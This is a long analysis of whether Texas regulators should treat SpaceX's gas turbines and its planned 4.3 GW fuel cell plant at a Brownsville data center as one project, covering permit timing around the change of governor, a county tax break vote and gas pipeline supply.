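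TCEQ did not answer Floodlight's specific questions but said it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules, including those on public participation. Crusoe cited its economic contribution to Abilene and said the ten turbines would serve only as backup, although their permits allow continuous use.

The state's case for standard permits is stronger than that reply suggests. TCEQ's technical summary says they suit facilities with similar operations, processes and emissions. Every applicant has to meet the same limit, and staff don't spend months repeating the same review for identical equipment. SpaceX's plant suits this approach unusually well, because it would have thousands of identical fuel cells that emit far less NOx than the standard permit allows. Faster permits also matter to developers whose expensive chips would otherwise sit idle.

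But a limit per megawatt-hour doesn't restrict the size of the plant. When TCEQ revised the standard permit in 2007, fuel cell plants rarely exceeded a few megawatts. A general finding that such units are clean is weak evidence about fine particle levels around 4.3 GW of them, on a site with hundreds of megawatts of turbines. There is a good case for modeling 13,000 Energy Servers together, even though reviewing one more on its own would be a waste of time.

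The lack of notice also matters more in Texas than it would in many other states. Hester writes that Texas has no agency that decides where power plants may go and no general environmental review law, so the air permit is in practice the main state approval for a private power plant. If that permit involves no notice or hearing, residents may have no other chance to raise objections with the state before construction.

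Public notice doesn't guarantee that residents can influence a permit decision. Residents filed more than 300 comments on Fermi's permits, and TCEQ's commissioners denied every request for a contested-case hearing, according to Public Citizen. In New Mexico, by contrast, Project Jupiter's developers dropped their planned turbines after thousands of comments, though the comments may not have been the only reason.

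The EPA has proposed to drop the federal requirement that states give notice and hold hearings before issuing minor permits, S&P Global reported in August. Industry supporters argue that the agency never gave clear rules on how states should involve the public. The change would make little difference to standard-permit registrations in Texas, which already go ahead without notice. It could matter more for case-by-case permits, where residents would have to rely on the notice and hearing rights in state law.

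## Whether the turbines and the fuel cells count as one project

SpaceX's two power plants would each emit less than 250 tons a year of any major pollutant, but together they would exceed that threshold. The turbine permit allows 248.86 tons of nitrogen oxides (NOx), and SpaceX estimates 57 tons for the fuel cells, for a total of about 306 tons. If TCEQ counts the plants as one project, both need major source review.

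Carbon monoxide would put the total over the threshold even more easily, because the fuel cells would emit 245 tons and the turbines could add only 5. Published accounts of the turbine permit give no carbon monoxide figure, but gas turbines with good catalysts typically emit 0.04 to 0.11 pounds per megawatt-hour. If the turbines averaged 406 MW, the most their NOx cap allows at the standard permit's emission rate, they would emit about 70 to 200 tons of carbon monoxide a year, bringing the total to roughly 315 to 445 tons. To stay within 5 tons at that output, they would have to emit less than a quarter as much carbon monoxide per megawatt-hour as the fuel cells.

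Before TCEQ adds up emissions from the turbines and the fuel cells, it must decide whether the two plants form a single source, which depends on who controls them, where they are and which industry they belong to. If they do, it must then decide whether SpaceX is carrying out one project there or two. SpaceX's claim that the projects are "economically independent" helps it mainly with the second question. That claim and the three conditions for a single source are better understood as belonging to separate steps, although 凤凰网科技, relaying TechCrunch, presents them as competing rules for TCEQ to choose between.

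### The single-source test

In 1979, in *Alabama Power v. Costle*, the federal appeals court in Washington told the EPA to define a source in a way that fits the common-sense idea of a plant. The EPA responded in 1980 with the test that still applies. The agency treats "pollutant-emitting activities" as one source if they meet all three conditions: they belong to the same industrial grouping, are on "contiguous or adjacent properties" and are under common control. Texas runs its own federally approved version of the permitting program, which has to be at least as strict.

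Common control is the easiest condition to judge, since SpaceX applied for both plants in its own name. The answer could change if an outside investor bought the fuel cells and sold SpaceX the power, a common way to finance Bloom's equipment. In a 2018 letter to Pennsylvania regulators about a landfill and a neighboring gas-processing plant, the EPA defined control as the power to dictate decisions that affect compliance with air pollution rules. Under that definition, the fuel cells might count as a separate source if an outside owner actually ran them, but not if the owner were a SpaceX subsidiary.

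The plants' locations also probably won't make them separate projects. The EPA once combined distant sites if they depended on each other, but a federal appeals court rejected that approach in 2012. In *Summit Petroleum v. EPA*, a case about a Michigan gas plant and roughly 100 wells scattered over 43 square miles, the court held that "adjacent" refers to physical distance. The EPA adopted the same view for most industries in 2019. This usually helps companies, but it hurts SpaceX if both plants are on the 444-acre tract, because SpaceX couldn't argue that they aren't adjacent just because they operate independently. A fence or road between the plants wouldn't change the result.

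SpaceX has a little more room to argue over the industry codes. The federal test uses the first two digits of the old Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) code. SpaceX gave the turbine site SIC code 7374, for data processing, which puts it in group 73. The 956 Report found that the same form also lists 22111, the electric power generation code in the newer North American system, but the federal test doesn't use that system. If SpaceX listed the fuel cells as an electric utility, they would fall in group 49.

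Even then, the difference probably wouldn't matter, because the EPA said in 1980 that a facility that mainly supports another belongs to the same source even if their codes differ. A power plant built to run one company's computers is a clear example. SpaceX could reply that each power plant supports a different data center, but both data centers would be in group 73.

The two plants are therefore very likely a single source if they share the tract. Their location is the weakest part of that conclusion, because the only published coordinates come from the turbine application.

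### When a second change triggers major review

Even if the turbines and fuel cells count as one source, the fuel cells would not automatically need major source review. Under the federal definition of a major source, a change at a plant that is still below the threshold needs this review only if the change "would constitute a major stationary source by itself." The agency compares the new equipment's emissions with 250 tons, without adding emissions from the existing equipment.

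Under their permit, the turbines stay below the 250-ton threshold for major source review, and SpaceX estimates that the fuel cells will too. If the fuel cells count as a separate change, SpaceX can add them without that review, even though the site's total emissions exceed 250 tons.

| TCEQ's finding | Emissions compared with 250 tons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources | each plant alone | no major source review |
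| One source, two projects | the fuel cells alone | no review now, but the site becomes major |
| One source, one project | both plants together | major source review |

A company can use the provision only once at each site. After the second change, the site is a major source, and the much lower cutoffs for significant increases apply to whatever the company adds next. About 375 MW of additional fuel cells running all year would reach the 10-ton cutoff for fine particles at the emission rate New Mexico used for Project Jupiter. Turbines emitting NOx at the standard permit's limit would reach the 40-ton cutoff at 65 MW. SpaceX could therefore use two steps to build equipment that emits close to 500 tons, but it would have great difficulty adding a large third step.

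This gives SpaceX another reason to ask for all 4.3 GW now. If it applied for half and returned later for the rest, the second half would probably need major source review.

The provision, however, is written for changes to a source that already exists. SpaceX applied for the fuel cells three days before TCEQ approved the turbines, and had given no start date for building them. A reviewer could reasonably see one new plant being built in stages and count everything from the beginning. SpaceX could answer that the federal definition covers a source that "may emit" pollution, so an authorized plant counts even before it runs. Neither reading is clearly wrong. SpaceX's case would be stronger if the fuel cells were approved long after the turbines started up. Approval before any turbine runs would make the two look more like a single construction project.

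### The EPA's standard for combining projects

Without a rule for combining projects, a company could divide a large expansion into pieces small enough to avoid review. In a January 2009 notice that still applies, the EPA told agencies to combine changes that are "substantially related," meaning that they depend on each other technically or economically. Two changes can also qualify if each could operate alone but would lose much of its benefit without the other.

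The notice makes it fairly hard to combine projects. Two changes don't count as one project just because they happen close together, or just because both serve the plant's overall purpose. Changes three or more years apart are presumed unrelated, though an agency can rebut that presumption. There is no opposite presumption for changes made close together, but the notice does acknowledge that related changes are likely to be planned together and to happen at around the same time.

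The Obama administration suspended the notice and proposed to revoke it in 2010, but never did. In November 2018, the first Trump administration ended the reconsideration and kept the 2009 interpretation. The EPA did not require states with their own approved programs to adopt it. TCEQ can therefore cite the 2018 position in approving SpaceX's plan, but could also take a stricter view.

According to 凤凰网科技, SpaceX's reasoning already appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The outlet is most likely referring to one of these two notices, since economic dependence is central to both. The notices mainly concern changes to existing plants, so SpaceX would still have to persuade TCEQ that the same standard suits a site where both plants are new.

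### The case for independence

SpaceX's best argument is that either plant would be useful without the other. The turbines could supply about 700 MW, enough for a large conventional data center. The fuel cells could supply several gigawatts to the Starmind computers, with spare units to cover breakdowns. SpaceX also applied for the turbines first and planned permanent replacements for them, so it evidently did not regard them as temporary power until the fuel cells arrived.

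TechCrunch's report that eight of the original 35 turbines would stay seems to contradict this last point, but it probably refers to the eight permanent 7E turbines in the September filing. Its figure of 244 tons of NOx fits those turbines and is too high for any eight of the original 35.

The confusion may have arisen because the original group also includes exactly eight GE Vernova machines, all smaller TM2500s. If those eight had stayed, they would have to emit 0.27 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour to reach 244 tons, nearly twice the standard permit's limit. The filing is also the more direct source. The remaining turbines are therefore almost certainly the 7Es, and the final combined NOx total would be about 301 tons instead of 306.

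SpaceX's other distinction is that the fuel cells would power chips designed for satellites, while the turbines would power conventional ones. But according to New Project Media, Musk also wants to use the Starmind computer's design on the ground because it would be simpler and cheaper than conventional racks. If so, SpaceX might eventually use the design in both data centers, which would make the difference in chips weaker evidence that it had planned two different businesses.

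Two data centers can share a power supply even if they use different chips. The EPA's standard concerns the connection between the changes that cause emissions. Here those changes are the power plants, and a plant that supplies several kinds of computer still counts as one.

### The evidence for one project

SpaceX submitted the two applications 66 days apart. Choosing more than 13,000 fuel cell units and preparing an application for them would take weeks at least, so SpaceX had probably begun considering them by the time it applied for the turbines, or very soon afterward. But a company can plan two independent projects at once, so the timing matters mainly when combined with other evidence that the turbines and fuel cells are one project.

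The tax notice is more awkward for SpaceX because Starbase officials used the singular in it, describing "a gas-fired power plant and super-compute facility." Opponents could use SpaceX's tax application as evidence that the company planned and financed both power plants together if it includes them in one investment, but the application would support SpaceX if it covers only the turbines and their data center. The company's job advertisements are weak evidence for either side. The 956 Report mentions one for an engineer with experience connecting power plants to data centers, which SpaceX would need for either plant.

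Shared equipment would be the strongest evidence against SpaceX, but the kind of sharing matters:

| Shared equipment | How strongly it suggests one project |
|---|---|
| Entrance road, offices, security | very weakly |
| One gas pipeline to the tract | weakly, unless one plant couldn't afford it alone |
| Batteries that smooth demand for both plants | moderately |
| Wiring that lets either plant supply both data centers | strongly |
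| Turbines that serve as the fuel cells' backup | very strongly |

The ratings are a judgment based on the EPA's standard, which doesn't rank equipment this way. Backup matters most because a site without a grid connection needs spare capacity. If SpaceX relies on the turbines to cover fuel cell failures, it can install fewer spare fuel cells, and each plant makes the other more valuable. That would fit the EPA's description of related changes even if each plant could technically run alone.

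The batteries already at the site don't show whether the turbines and fuel cells are one project, since the turbines alone would justify having batteries. TCEQ could ask for an electrical diagram showing whether the batteries also connect to the fuel cells, which would be much more informative than another photograph.

On the public evidence, SpaceX has a somewhat better case than its opponents under the EPA's 2018 position, if the power systems really are separate. The case would be weak if the two plants shared backup. It would also be weaker under an older EPA approach that gave more weight to a company's overall plan.

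### Earlier disputes over split projects

That older approach is clearest in a 1993 EPA memo about 3M, which had sought a series of minor permits for a research center in Maplewood, Minnesota. EPA staff listed signs that a company was dividing a project to avoid review, including several minor applications within a short time, funding requests that treated the work as a whole, and public statements about how the company planned to run the plant. Staff could also consider whether each piece made economic sense on its own.

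Several of these signs appear in Brownsville. SpaceX filed two applications in little more than two months, each with emissions of a pollutant just under 250 tons, and asked for a tax break on what officials described as one development. But the 2009 notice narrowed the 3M approach, partly because almost any two changes at a plant contribute to its overall business. The memo can still show what evidence to look for, though SpaceX could fairly object if TCEQ treated it as the current test.

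Project Jupiter is a closer parallel, because New Mexico's air quality bureau treated the two gas plants in the project's original design as separate. The applications for those plants sought permission to emit more than 14 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to *Project Jupiter unveils less polluting power plan* (2026). The bureau's decision shows that a regulator may accept two plants for one campus, but it is a weak precedent because the developers withdrew the applications before any court could rule on the split.

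Project Jupiter's developers in New Mexico divided similar gas-fired equipment between two plants. SpaceX's split is easier to defend in that it proposes different technologies for its two plants and says they would serve different computers. But SpaceX controls both plants and has described one development to local officials, which makes its split harder to defend than Project Jupiter's on that point.

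Michael Koerber, a former deputy director of the EPA's air quality planning office, has criticized "Lego-style" permitting, in which some developers divide a large facility on paper into small blocks and get a minor permit for each, according to 凤凰网科技, citing a September report in a trade publication. SpaceX's approach resembles this, but Koerber was speaking about developers in general, before SpaceX applied for the fuel cells. The comparison also leaves out the difference between a developer that invents a division and one that builds separate facilities at different times. The "by itself" provision exists for the second kind.

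### What TCEQ could do

TCEQ could accept SpaceX's argument and register the fuel cells as a separate project. It could also ask for electrical diagrams, gas supply plans and the dates when SpaceX approved each plant's budget. If the answers supported SpaceX's claim that the projects are independent, TCEQ could make the separation a condition of the permit, for example by forbidding SpaceX from powering the Starmind computers with the turbines. SpaceX would lose some flexibility, but TCEQ's decision would be easier to defend.

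If TCEQ counted the turbines and fuel cells as one project, SpaceX could still avoid major source review by accepting a combined limit below 250 tons a year for each pollutant. The NOx limit would be manageable: with the fuel cells emitting 57 tons, the turbines would have to stay below 193 tons. They could then average about 315 MW at the standard permit's emission rate, or 550 MW at 0.08 pounds per megawatt-hour.

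Carbon monoxide would require a larger cut in the fuel cells' output. They could average no more than about 3.2 GW if the turbines emitted 70 tons of it, and less than 0.9 GW if the turbines emitted 200 tons.

A cap like the one Project Jupiter's developers proposed might solve the problem. Limiting the fuel cells to 65% of their nameplate capacity, or about 2.8 GW, would reduce their carbon monoxide emissions to 159 tons and leave about 90 tons for the turbines. Turbines with good catalysts could probably stay within that amount. SpaceX needs some spare fuel cells anyway, so the cap would reduce its usable power by less than the 1.5 GW of lost capacity. The company could also give up the turbines and run the fuel cells uncapped, which would keep emissions just under the threshold.

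### What the EPA could do

The EPA can sometimes overrule a state. Federal law lets it order a company to stop building a major source that lacks the right permit, and in 2004 the US Supreme Court upheld its use of that power to override an Alaska decision. It can also seek penalties of more than $120,000 a day. The current EPA is unlikely to do either, because the Trump administration has made data center construction a national priority (Arnold & Porter, *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless*, 2026). But the usual time limit for federal civil penalties is five years, so a later administration could take a different view of the permit and seek them.

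None of the EPA's 2026 changes that the law firm lists would alter the single-source test or the standard for combining projects. Two could still affect SpaceX, including one that lets a company build the parts of a major source that don't emit pollution before it has a permit. SpaceX could therefore continue building some of the data center during a long review, which makes losing the argument less damaging.

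The other excludes turbines from the rules for stationary sources if they qualify as mobile equipment. xAI has made a similar claim about its trailer-mounted turbines in Mississippi, and Thomas describes SpaceX's first 35 turbines in Texas as mobile too. If they legally counted as mobile, SpaceX could try to leave their emissions out of the total. But SpaceX registered them with TCEQ as a power plant, and the permanent 7E turbines could hardly qualify as mobile, so relying on this exclusion would at most postpone the problem.

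### What a court could do

A person affected by a TCEQ decision can challenge it in a state court in Travis County, generally within 30 days. That leaves little time when the agency gives no public notice. If an approval took as long to become public as the fuel-cell application did, more than half of that time would be gone. A court that found TCEQ's reasoning inadequate would most likely send the decision back to the agency. Hester lists a new Texas appeals court and lawsuits over potential to emit among the developments that could slow the state's permitting.

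Opponents could also sue under the Clean Air Act. According to Arnold & Porter, the act lets "any person" sue over a violation of an emission standard or limit after notifying the federal government, unless the government is already diligently prosecuting the violation. In 2004, the federal appeals court in New York allowed residents to argue that a planned wood-products factory needed a major permit even though the state had classed it as minor. That precedent would be useful to SpaceX's opponents, but it doesn't bind courts in Texas.

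The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, has been less receptive. In 2008 it rejected a suit against the power company TXU over a coal plant, holding that citizens could not use the Clean Air Act's preconstruction provision against a company that had a permit or was getting one. TXU was going through major source review, however, which SpaceX is trying to avoid. Opponents could argue that a minor permit is the wrong permit and shouldn't protect the company. The Justice Department might also intervene, as it has in the suit over xAI's Mississippi turbines, which SpaceX tried and failed to get dismissed, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

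Opponents could raise the issue again when SpaceX applies for its federal operating permit, because the public can ask the EPA to object to such permits. In a 2020 case about ExxonMobil's Baytown plant, the Fifth Circuit let the EPA refuse to reopen an earlier construction permit at that stage. The EPA has sometimes justified such refusals by saying that the public already had a chance to comment and sue. SpaceX would have a harder time arguing this if TCEQ registers the fuel cells without notice, but the fuel cells could already be running by the operating permit stage.

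## When the state will decide and under which governor

SpaceX filed its fuel-cell application on 13 November, the day Governor Greg Abbott's office cleared TCEQ to resume approving data-center permits. Abbott, a Republican, leaves office on 19 January 2027, 67 days after the filing. His successor, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, has promised to halt new data-center permits until legislators pass stricter laws.

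### The pause and the restart

Abbott was still promoting Texas as a center of AI development in November 2025, but rural communities turned against data centers the following year. In August 2026 he told the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to audit every data center seeking a connection. On 21 September he extended the pause to environmental permits. He wrote to the agency that "TCEQ will issue no permits sought by data center projects" until ERCOT and the Texas Water Development Board had completed their audits. He also wanted TCEQ to consider the results in its later permit decisions (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*).

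The pause covered power plants as well as data centers. TCEQ's interim executive director told Abbott in October that it applied to infrastructure "directly supporting data centers" (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). SpaceX had submitted its turbine application thirteen days before the pause began, and the application was still pending on election day.

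Texas still issued some permits after Abbott's order. The advocacy groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks that followed (Baddour 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). At least six were approvals for stormwater runoff from construction sites. TCEQ then suspended 17 construction approvals and shut down its automated filing system (Mesa 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Air permits for power plants, however, seem to have stopped. Cleanview, a research firm that checks the state's database daily, saw none for data-center gas plants in almost two months.

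Hinojosa beat Abbott on 3 November. Ten days later Abbott's office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers would affect communities, and on 16 November the agency approved SpaceX's turbines. Scott (2026) reports in *SpaceX (NASDAQ: SPCE) Wins Texas Air Permit 24 Days Early* that TCEQ issued eight power plant permits that day, three of them to SpaceX, but doesn't identify the other two SpaceX permits. They are unlikely to cover the fuel cells, since TechCrunch reported two weeks later that TCEQ had yet to rule on those.

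SpaceX could have timed its application this way without knowing that the pause was about to end. An application for 13,000 fuel cells takes weeks to prepare, and Hinojosa had been predicting for months that Abbott would lift the pause after the election, so any developer could have planned for that.

### The dispute over the restart

Permitting restarted before Abbott's conditions were clearly met. ERCOT had received answers from 433 of 465 projects by 5 November, enough for "a statistically meaningful analysis," according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a reprint of a Texas Tribune story. But ERCOT did not plan to publish its findings until 10 December, and the state's electricity regulators were due to discuss them a week later. Abbott had also asked about more than community impact, and the reported notice to TCEQ did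 not mention the water audit.

Public Citizen objects to the restart and to how TCEQ handled it, and has called on the commissioners to resign. The group's Kathryn Guerra said TCEQ had begun issuing permits without sharing ERCOT's results or explaining how it would use them. TCEQ spokesperson Laura Lopez said the agency had "resumed its normal permit review process" and would judge applications under all applicable state and federal laws.

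TCEQ has the better legal argument, because Abbott imposed the pause by letter, while Texas law requires the agency to grant a permit within a reasonable time to an applicant that meets the requirements. Public Citizen's complaint is stronger on whether residents can trust the state, because Abbott told them TCEQ would use the audits and the agency resumed work before anyone could read them.

ERCOT's findings would probably have made little difference to SpaceX's application, because the audit covers data centers that want to connect to the grid and SpaceX plans to run its site without a connection. The water audit could be more relevant, since SpaceX hasn't said how much water it would need to cool the computers.

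Developers' main concern is time. According to Scott, SpaceX told investors in May that it had brought its first Memphis computing cluster online in 122 days and the first cluster at a second facility in 91 days. At that speed, an eight-week pause is a large part of a construction schedule.

Thomas reports that Cleanview's satellite images show SpaceX installing turbines before TCEQ approved them. Environmental groups filed a complaint with the agency on 13 November. SpaceX replied that federal law allows such turbines to run for up to a year before they need a permit. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle whether SpaceX broke Texas's own rule, which requires authorization before work begins.

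### How much Texas could approve before the handover

TCEQ approved 2.9 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers within days of the restart, by Cleanview's count. The firm found 38 more applications pending and estimated that the agency could approve 6 to 10 GW before Hinojosa takes office. Including the new 2.9 GW, developers held permits for 24 GW, but only about 3 GW was operating or under construction.

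Cleanview's staff based the estimate on how far each application had progressed and how long TCEQ had taken to process similar ones. The method is reasonable, but past timelines may not predict how quickly an agency works through a backlog in the last weeks of an administration. Thomas doesn't give a probability for each project, so outsiders can't check how the firm arrived at the range.

Cleanview's estimate almost certainly leaves out SpaceX's fuel cells. Thomas published it on 18 November, five days after SpaceX applied and twelve days before Bloomberg reported the application. The article discusses SpaceX's turbines at length but doesn't mention fuel cells. An application for 4.3 GW would have made up 43% to 72% of the estimate, so Thomas would very likely have mentioned it. If TCEQ approved the fuel cells too, the total before the handover could reach 10 to 14 GW.

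The prospects of the other applications depend heavily on how far along each one was before the pause. VoltaGrid, which is building a gas plant for an OpenAI data center in Shackelford County, is waiting for a 2.6 GW permit. TCEQ had expected to issue it on 15 December, but the pause delayed it, and Thomas thinks it will probably be issued under Abbott. Thomas sees much more risk for Nexus Data Centers, which is building a campus for Anthropic south of Dallas and has permission for less than a third of the 1.6 GW it needs.

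### Whether TCEQ could decide by 19 January

If SpaceX used the standard permit, as seems likely, few steps remain. TCEQ staff check the form and fee, which usually takes days. A reviewer then verifies the emissions calculations and confirms that the plant doesn't need major source review. If something is missing, the reviewer sends questions, and each round can add a week or more. A manager can then sign the approval on the executive director's behalf, without a vote by the commissioners.

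The turbine application is the best guide to how long this takes. TCEQ approved it after 69 days, and the same interval would put the fuel-cell decision on 21 January, two days too late. But the pause accounted for 53 of the 69 days, so approval took 16 days without it, though staff may have kept reviewing the application while they were unable to approve it.

Texas's general rule for standard permits also lets a company start building 45 days after TCEQ receives its registration if the agency hasn't responded. For the fuel cells, that would be 28 December. However, the standard permit for power generation appears to require written approval, so SpaceX probably couldn't start building without it.

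The dates below are estimates based on usual review times and a filing date of 13 November.

| Route | Remaining steps | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard permit, few questions | staff review and approval letter | mid-December to mid-January |
| Standard permit, close scrutiny of whether the two plants are one project | several rounds of questions, possibly new limits | January to March |
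| Case-by-case permit | public notices, full review, comments, possible hearing | late summer 2027 or later |
| Major source review | the same, with air modeling and federal control requirements | end of 2027 or later |

A decision before 19 January is therefore feasible only under the standard permit, and even then the chance is perhaps a little better than even. TCEQ has shown that it wants to move quickly, and the fuel cells easily meet the permit's limit for nitrogen oxides. But they meet the carbon monoxide limit only narrowly, and a reviewer who took the one-project question seriously would need more than a few days to answer it. The end-of-year holidays and the 38 other applications could also slow the review.

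The commissioners also have some reason to be careful, because they will probably still be in office after Abbott leaves and would have to defend a rushed approval to a governor who campaigned against them. TechCrunch asked TCEQ how it would treat the two SpaceX plants and had received no answer by 1 December, according to 凤凰网科技.

### What Hinojosa could change

Hinojosa told a Texas television station before the election that her moratorium would apply to "any new permits." It would presumably block the fuel cells if TCEQ were still reviewing SpaceX's application on 19 January. She could issue a letter like Abbott's on her first day, and Mesa notes that she could also choose which commissioner chairs TCEQ.

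Hinojosa would still have limited control over TCEQ. Three commissioners run the agency and choose its executive director, whose staff handle most permits. The commissioners serve staggered six-year terms, and a Texas governor generally can't remove a predecessor's appointees. The next term is due to end in August 2027, so without resignations Hinojosa would not have appointed a majority until 2029. If the commissioners resigned, as Public Citizen has demanded, she could fill their seats much sooner, subject to confirmation by the state Senate.

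Abbott had appointed the commissioners who followed his letter, and they might not follow one from Hinojosa. If they did, a developer with a complete application could sue, arguing that a governor's letter can't override the agency's duty to decide. An open-ended moratorium would be easier to challenge than Abbott's pause, which lasted less than eight weeks and was tied to an audit.

New legislation would be more secure, but slower. The Legislature meets on 12 January, and bills passed in the spring would generally take effect on 1 September, or sooner if two thirds of each chamber vote for that. Hinojosa wants developers to show that households won't pay more for power or water, and communities to have a say in where data centers go. She would also require union labor and ban nondisclosure agreements.

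The proposal with the clearest support would repeal the sales-tax exemption for large data centers. Mesa reports that 23 of the 31 senators back it, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee. If SpaceX qualifies for the exemption, repeal could cost it up to $1.5 billion, which is the 6.25% state tax applied to all of a $24 billion investment. Much of that spending wouldn't be taxed, because the tax doesn't apply to land or most construction labor.

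Permits that TCEQ has already issued would be much harder to undo. A governor can't cancel them, and the agency generally needs a legal ground, such as a serious violation, to revoke one. The Texas constitution also restricts retroactive laws. A standard permit protects a company somewhat less than an individual one, because TCEQ can tighten the terms for everyone registered under it, but existing plants normally get at least two years to comply. SpaceX would therefore be much better off with an approval on 18 January than with an application still pending on 20 January.

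Hinojosa may prefer to bargain. She has said since the election that she doesn't hate data centers and looks forward to working with Musk if it benefits Texans, even though he spent about $224 million on Texas politics this election cycle, nearly all of it for the Republican Senate candidate, Ken Paxton. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen expect Abbott's late approvals to lead other Democrats to demand a firmer position from her, making a deal less likely in the near term.

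### Cameron County and the jobs

SpaceX asked Cameron County for a tax break on 15 October and revised the request on 9 November, four days before applying for the fuel cells. On 17 November, the day after TCEQ approved SpaceX's turbines, the county's commissioners spent several hours in closed session and then voted three to two against giving notice of a public hearing on 29 December, according to Mosbrucker-Garza (2026), in *Cameron County commissioners block tax break request for SpaceX’s $24B data center*.

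The vote stopped the request before the commissioners could examine its final terms. County Judge Eddie Treviño Jr., who heads the commissioners' court, and Joey Lopez voted to continue. Lopez wanted to see the figures first, which doesn't amount to support for the tax break. Marigny (2026), in *Cameron County rejects SpaceX tax break request*, doesn't say why the three others voted no. Critics of such deals generally argue that large companies shouldn't get tax breaks for projects that increase demand for roads, utilities and other public services.

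In return for the exemption, SpaceX offered the county annual payments in place of some of the tax. The size of the tax break would have depended on those payments, and the amounts aren't public. The company estimated the project's taxable value at $13.8 billion in the first year. At an assumed county rate of 0.4%, the tax on that would be about $55 million.

Two days after the vote, SpaceX argued in a statement that agreed payments would be more predictable than ordinary tax because computing equipment loses value quickly. This is a fair point about the later years, when the chips would be worth much less. But the county would collect the most tax in the early years, and without the payment figures, nobody outside the talks can tell whether SpaceX's offer would have made up for that lost revenue.

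The strongest local argument for the project is employment. SpaceX projected about 5,550 temporary construction jobs and 500 permanent ones. The permanent jobs would be welcome in a region with low wages, though the investment comes to $48 million for each of them. Some of the construction jobs would probably go to specialists from elsewhere.

After the vote, SpaceX said it was still interested in talking to local governments, and it did not threaten to cancel or move the project. That weakens the case that the county needed to offer a tax break to get the jobs. The commissioners could consider a new request.

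## Whether the gas and the fuel cells can be supplied

If TCEQ approves the plant, SpaceX will still need a very large supply of gas and more fuel cells than Bloom says it can make in two years. TCEQ doesn't check whether SpaceX can get them, and nobody has announced a contract for either.

### How much gas the plant would use

At full output, 4.3 GW of fuel cells would use 0.58 to 0.71 billion cubic feet of gas a day. They would generate 103.2 million kilowatt-hours a day, and Bloom's data sheet gives a heat rate of 5,811 to 7,127 Btu per kilowatt-hour, so they would need 600 to 736 billion Btu of gas a day, at about 1,037 Btu per cubic foot of pipeline gas. At Bloom's lifetime average efficiency of 54%, the plant would use 0.70 billion cubic feet a day, about as much as four million average American homes use.

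Scaling up the gas limit in New Mexico's draft permit for Project Jupiter to 4.3 GW gives 0.65 billion cubic feet a day, which is within the same range.

Actual gas use depends on how well the fuel cells perform as they age. The investigative outlet Hunterbrook disputes Bloom's performance claims in *Do Bloom’s Fuel Cells Work as Claimed?*, and Bloom has rejected an earlier Hunterbrook report about its accounts. Each percentage point of efficiency lost near the lifetime average would add about 13 million cubic feet of gas a day. That would raise costs slightly but wouldn't change the size of pipeline SpaceX needs.

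The turbines next door would use another 0.1 to 0.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, depending on how hard SpaceX runs them. With both plants at full output, the site could need close to 0.9 billion cubic feet a day.

### The pipelines around Brownsville

Two large pipelines matter most here. Valley Crossing, which the Canadian company Enbridge owns, carries gas from the Agua Dulce trading hub, near Corpus Christi, to Brownsville and then under the Gulf to Mexico. Rio Bravo, in which Enbridge holds a minority interest, follows a similar route to the Rio Grande LNG export terminal. The terminals' gas needs in this table are estimated from their planned output.

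| Pipeline or user | Billion cubic feet a day | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Valley Crossing | 2.6 capacity | running since 2018 |
| Rio Bravo | 4.5 capacity | planned to open in stages |
| Rio Grande LNG, all five units | about 4.3 | under construction |
| Texas LNG | about 0.6 | planned |
| SpaceX fuel cells | 0.58 to 0.71 | permit requested |
| SpaceX turbines | 0.1 to 0.2 | permit approved |

The fuel cells would use about a quarter of the Valley Crossing pipeline's capacity, or slightly more gas than the Texas LNG terminal. Texas has enough gas for that, but pipeline space is hard to get because other customers have already reserved most of it.

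Mexico's state electricity company holds the long-term contract for Valley Crossing. The company has often used much less than the full 2.6 billion cubic feet, but a newer pipeline in southern Mexico gives it a reason to take more. Texas LNG also plans to draw its gas from Valley Crossing. Rio Bravo should have spare capacity while the export terminal starts up, but very little once all five units are running.

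SpaceX could buy unused space from one of these customers, at least for the first few hundred megawatts. It could also pay a pipeline's owners to add compressors, which push more gas through the same pipe. Or it could build its own line to Agua Dulce, well over a hundred miles away. That would probably take two years or more, though a pipeline that stays within Texas doesn't need the federal certificate required for an interstate line.

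For a site without a grid connection, the type of gas contract matters as much as the volume. A customer with "firm" service has a guaranteed share of the pipeline's capacity, while the operator can cut off "interruptible" customers when capacity runs short. SpaceX could start a few units on interruptible gas, but running gigawatts of computers that way would be reckless.

Even firm service doesn't protect against a shortage at the wells. Texas gas production fell by almost half during the freeze of February 2021. SpaceX could store liquefied gas for such an emergency, but a tank the size of those at export terminals would supply the plant for only five or six days.

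### SpaceX's own pipelines and wells

SpaceX is building up a gas business to fuel its rockets. In June it planned to start work within a month on Starpipe, an eight-mile pipeline to its Texas launch facilities, according to county filings described in Reuters' *SpaceX plans to build ‘Starpipe’ natural gas pipeline to fuel Starship rockets* (2026).

Starpipe is unlikely to supply the fuel cells. The data center tract is about 13 miles west of the launch pad, so an eight-mile line from the launch site would end several miles short. The rockets also need far less gas than the fuel cells. A Starship launch uses roughly 60 million cubic feet, so 25 launches a year would use about as much as the fuel cells would in a little over two days. SpaceX could extend the line or lay a bigger pipe than its rockets need, but there is no public sign of either.

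SpaceX's reasons for owning pipelines would apply to a data center too. The company has also asked to build a 32-mile line to Cape Canaveral, Florida, and Ted Kury, an energy researcher at the University of Florida, thinks it wants control over supply and price. In Oil & Gas Watch's *SpaceX gets into gas pipeline business to fuel rockets*, Kury says a company that rents space in someone else's pipeline is "at the mercy of the contract."

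SpaceX once considered drilling for gas as well. Saleem's 2021 article *As SpaceX Gears up To Build Natural Gas-Related Infrastructure* describes a plan for at least five wells and a 250 MW power plant near the launch site. The nearest productive gas field was at least 70 miles away. SpaceX dropped the power plant before federal regulators finished their review in 2022.

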